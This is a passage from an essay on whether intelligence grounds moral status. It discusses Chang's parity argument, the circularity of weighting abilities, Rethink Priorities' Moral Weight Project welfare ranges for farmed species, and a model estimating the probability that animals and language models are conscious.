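Chang argues in small steps that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable in creativity. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and terrible composer. Chang then imagines Talentlessi improving a little at a time until he is as good as Mozart. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too. Chang admits that this looks like the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but argues that vagueness isn't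 the explanation here.

Chang uses a dessert example to argue that ignorance doesn't always explain why we can't rank two things. You are the authority on whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you, yet you may find that neither does, even after someone improves the pie with whipped cream. Nobody has that authority over which of two minds is more intelligent, so ignorance is a more plausible explanation when we can't rank them. But if the ranking depends on how much weight each ability deserves, more testing may not settle it.

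Whether the AI and the person are on a par in intelligence or incomparable, the AI isn't more intelligent, so the argument from intelligence to moral status can't show that it has a higher status. The two aren't equally intelligent either, so we can't infer equal status from equal intelligence. Someone who thinks they should have equal status needs another reason, such as a threshold that both have passed.

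The distinction matters more when we have to choose. According to *Hard Choices*, if two options are equally good, it is rational to pick either, but if they are incomparable, we have no rational basis for choosing between them. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can make a choice rational by committing ourselves to one of them. This account is attractive for choosing a career but less so for deciding whom to rescue, because people could commit themselves to their own kind whenever the comparison was close.

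### Weights that already contain a moral judgement

We can always force a ranking by giving each ability a weight. Suppose an AI scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in caring for others, while a person scores 50 and 90. The AI comes first if mathematics has more than about 53 percent of the weight.

Suppose someone gives mathematics 70 percent of the weight because they think it is the nobler achievement, finds that the AI ranks higher, and concludes that the AI matters more. This argument is circular because their judgement about what is noble determined the ranking. People can use the calculation to see what their values imply, but it can't give them an independent reason to hold those values. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly warn against treating intelligence as an objective scale while "privileging the skills we happen to most value".

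One reply is that we can choose weights without relying on our values. An employer can look for the weights that best predict how well people do a job, and an AI researcher for those that best predict success on new tasks. Evidence can show that such weights are wrong, so they aren't just a matter of taste.

This avoids the circularity as long as the conclusion is about prediction. But to draw a conclusion about moral status, we would also have to assume that more useful beings matter more for their own sake, and few people believe that a toothache is worse because the person who has it is a good engineer.

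A more promising approach would be to choose weights that predict something morally important, such as how intensely a being can suffer. But to find those weights, we would already need to know how intensely some beings can suffer. People can at least describe their pain, but researchers who compare people with chickens have no such reports from the chickens.

### The Moral Weight Project

The fullest attempt to compare species in this way is the Moral Weight Project, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities carried out in 2021 and 2022 under the philosopher Bob Fischer. It estimates the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species relative to a human's, rather than ranking the species by intelligence. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at one time.

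Fischer's team assumes that welfare consists entirely of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. Given these assumptions, an animal with half a human's welfare range has half as much at stake at its best and worst moments. Because the assumptions are stated, readers can see how the measurement leads to a moral conclusion, and those who think animals have a lower moral status can apply a further discount.

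Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly. The team therefore started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals to learn or to choose between options. It then searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that might go with more intense feelings, including parental care and the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward. After combining several models, it adjusted the results for the chance that each species is sentient and for possible differences in how fast animals experience time. Some of the results are as follows, with a human at 1:

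| Species | Median | Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The median for chickens is meant for comparing benefits. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because it ignores how long each lives. Suppose that hens in cages are half as badly off as they could be, and that hens outside cages are a quarter as badly off. On the median estimate, keeping 12 hens out of cages for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life. On the 95th percentile estimate it takes about 5 hens, and on the 5th percentile it takes 2,000. These numbers also assume that hens can feel as good as they can feel bad.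 If a hen's welfare could range from −9 to 1 instead of from −5 to 5, leaving the cage would do her almost twice as much good.

Counting neurons would be much simpler. A human has about 86 billion and a chicken about 220 million, a ratio of 390 to 1, so if moral weight were proportional to neurons, a chicken would count for about 0.003. Rethink Priorities rejects neuron counts as the sole measure for several reasons:

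- Processing power also depends on how neurons are connected and how fast they signal.
- Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with more brain tissue in the relevant areas, and others link it with less.
- Bees have few neurons but can learn flexibly and even seem to play.
- Greater intelligence needn't make feelings more intense, and might make some suffering easier to bear. A person in pain can think about when it will end, which many animals may be unable to do.

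It still accepts neuron counts as one piece of evidence among many. The gap between the two estimates for chickens also depends partly on scaling. If we raise the neuron ratio to the power of 0.185 instead of using it directly, a chicken counts for 0.33, almost exactly the project's median. Counting neurons more accurately wouldn't show us which power to use.

Some critics question the project's assumption of hedonism because they think human welfare includes goods such as achievement and freedom, which most animals can't enjoy. Fischer's team replies that pleasure and pain matter so much on most theories of welfare that rejecting hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. Critics also object that scientists have rarely looked for many of the traits in these species, and that most of the animals probably lack some of them. Fischer's team calls this a good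 objection and thinks it might justify a discount of 25 to 50 percent.

One commenter adjusted the estimates for prior beliefs about how much animals matter. Fischer replied that such beliefs tend to reflect how much people care about chickens, not how intensely chickens feel. If so, the adjustment would bring back the circularity the project was designed to avoid.

More basically, the team has no independent way to check its results. It finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but kept that result because it knew no principled way to correct it. It also can't tell whether a self-concept should count ten times as much as parental care. Fischer calls the estimates placeholders, and their ranges are too wide to treat the medians as exchange rates between species. The estimates are better evidence against the confident assumption that a chicken's pain is hundreds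 of times less important than a person's.

### Intelligence without sentience

A reader asked Fischer whether the method could be extended to AI models such as GPT-4. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest counterpart, a model that estimates how likely a system is to be conscious but not how much it could enjoy or suffer.

The researchers combined 13 views of what consciousness depends on with 206 observable indicators, such as whether a system has a model of itself. They initially assumed that every system had a one-in-six chance of being conscious, then revised that probability using the indicators. It rose to 85 percent for humans and 49 percent for chickens, and fell to 8 percent for 2024 language models and 0.6 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

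Shiller and colleagues warn against reading these probabilities literally, because they depend heavily on an arbitrary starting probability. By their estimates, chickens are about six times as likely to be conscious as the language models. Starting at 50 percent, with evidence of the same strength, would make them less than three times as likely. The order of the four systems stayed the same for every starting probability they tried, so the results support the ranking better than the ratios. Even the ranking is tentative, since only two experts completed the survey about chickens, and newer AI models might do better.

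Chickens scored higher than the language models on 11 of the 13 views. The exceptions were the view that consciousness depends on complex thinking and the view that it is present in whatever seems like a person. So on most views, the language models were less likely than chickens to feel anything, even though they were better at intellectual tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this kind of separation in unfamiliar minds. They consider two reasons intelligence might matter morally. If it matters for its own sake, an AI could deserve moral concern even if its intelligence were very unlike ours. But if it matters because intelligent beings also tend to be sentient or to belong to a moral community, we can't assume that it matters in an AI, which might be intelligent without having either trait.

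The same problem would affect any attempt to extend the Moral Weight Project to AI. Fischer's team treats certain abilities as evidence of intense feelings because of what pleasure and pain probably do for animals. An AI might develop the same abilities because they helped it predict text or score well in training, in which case they would be much weaker evidence that it could suffer.
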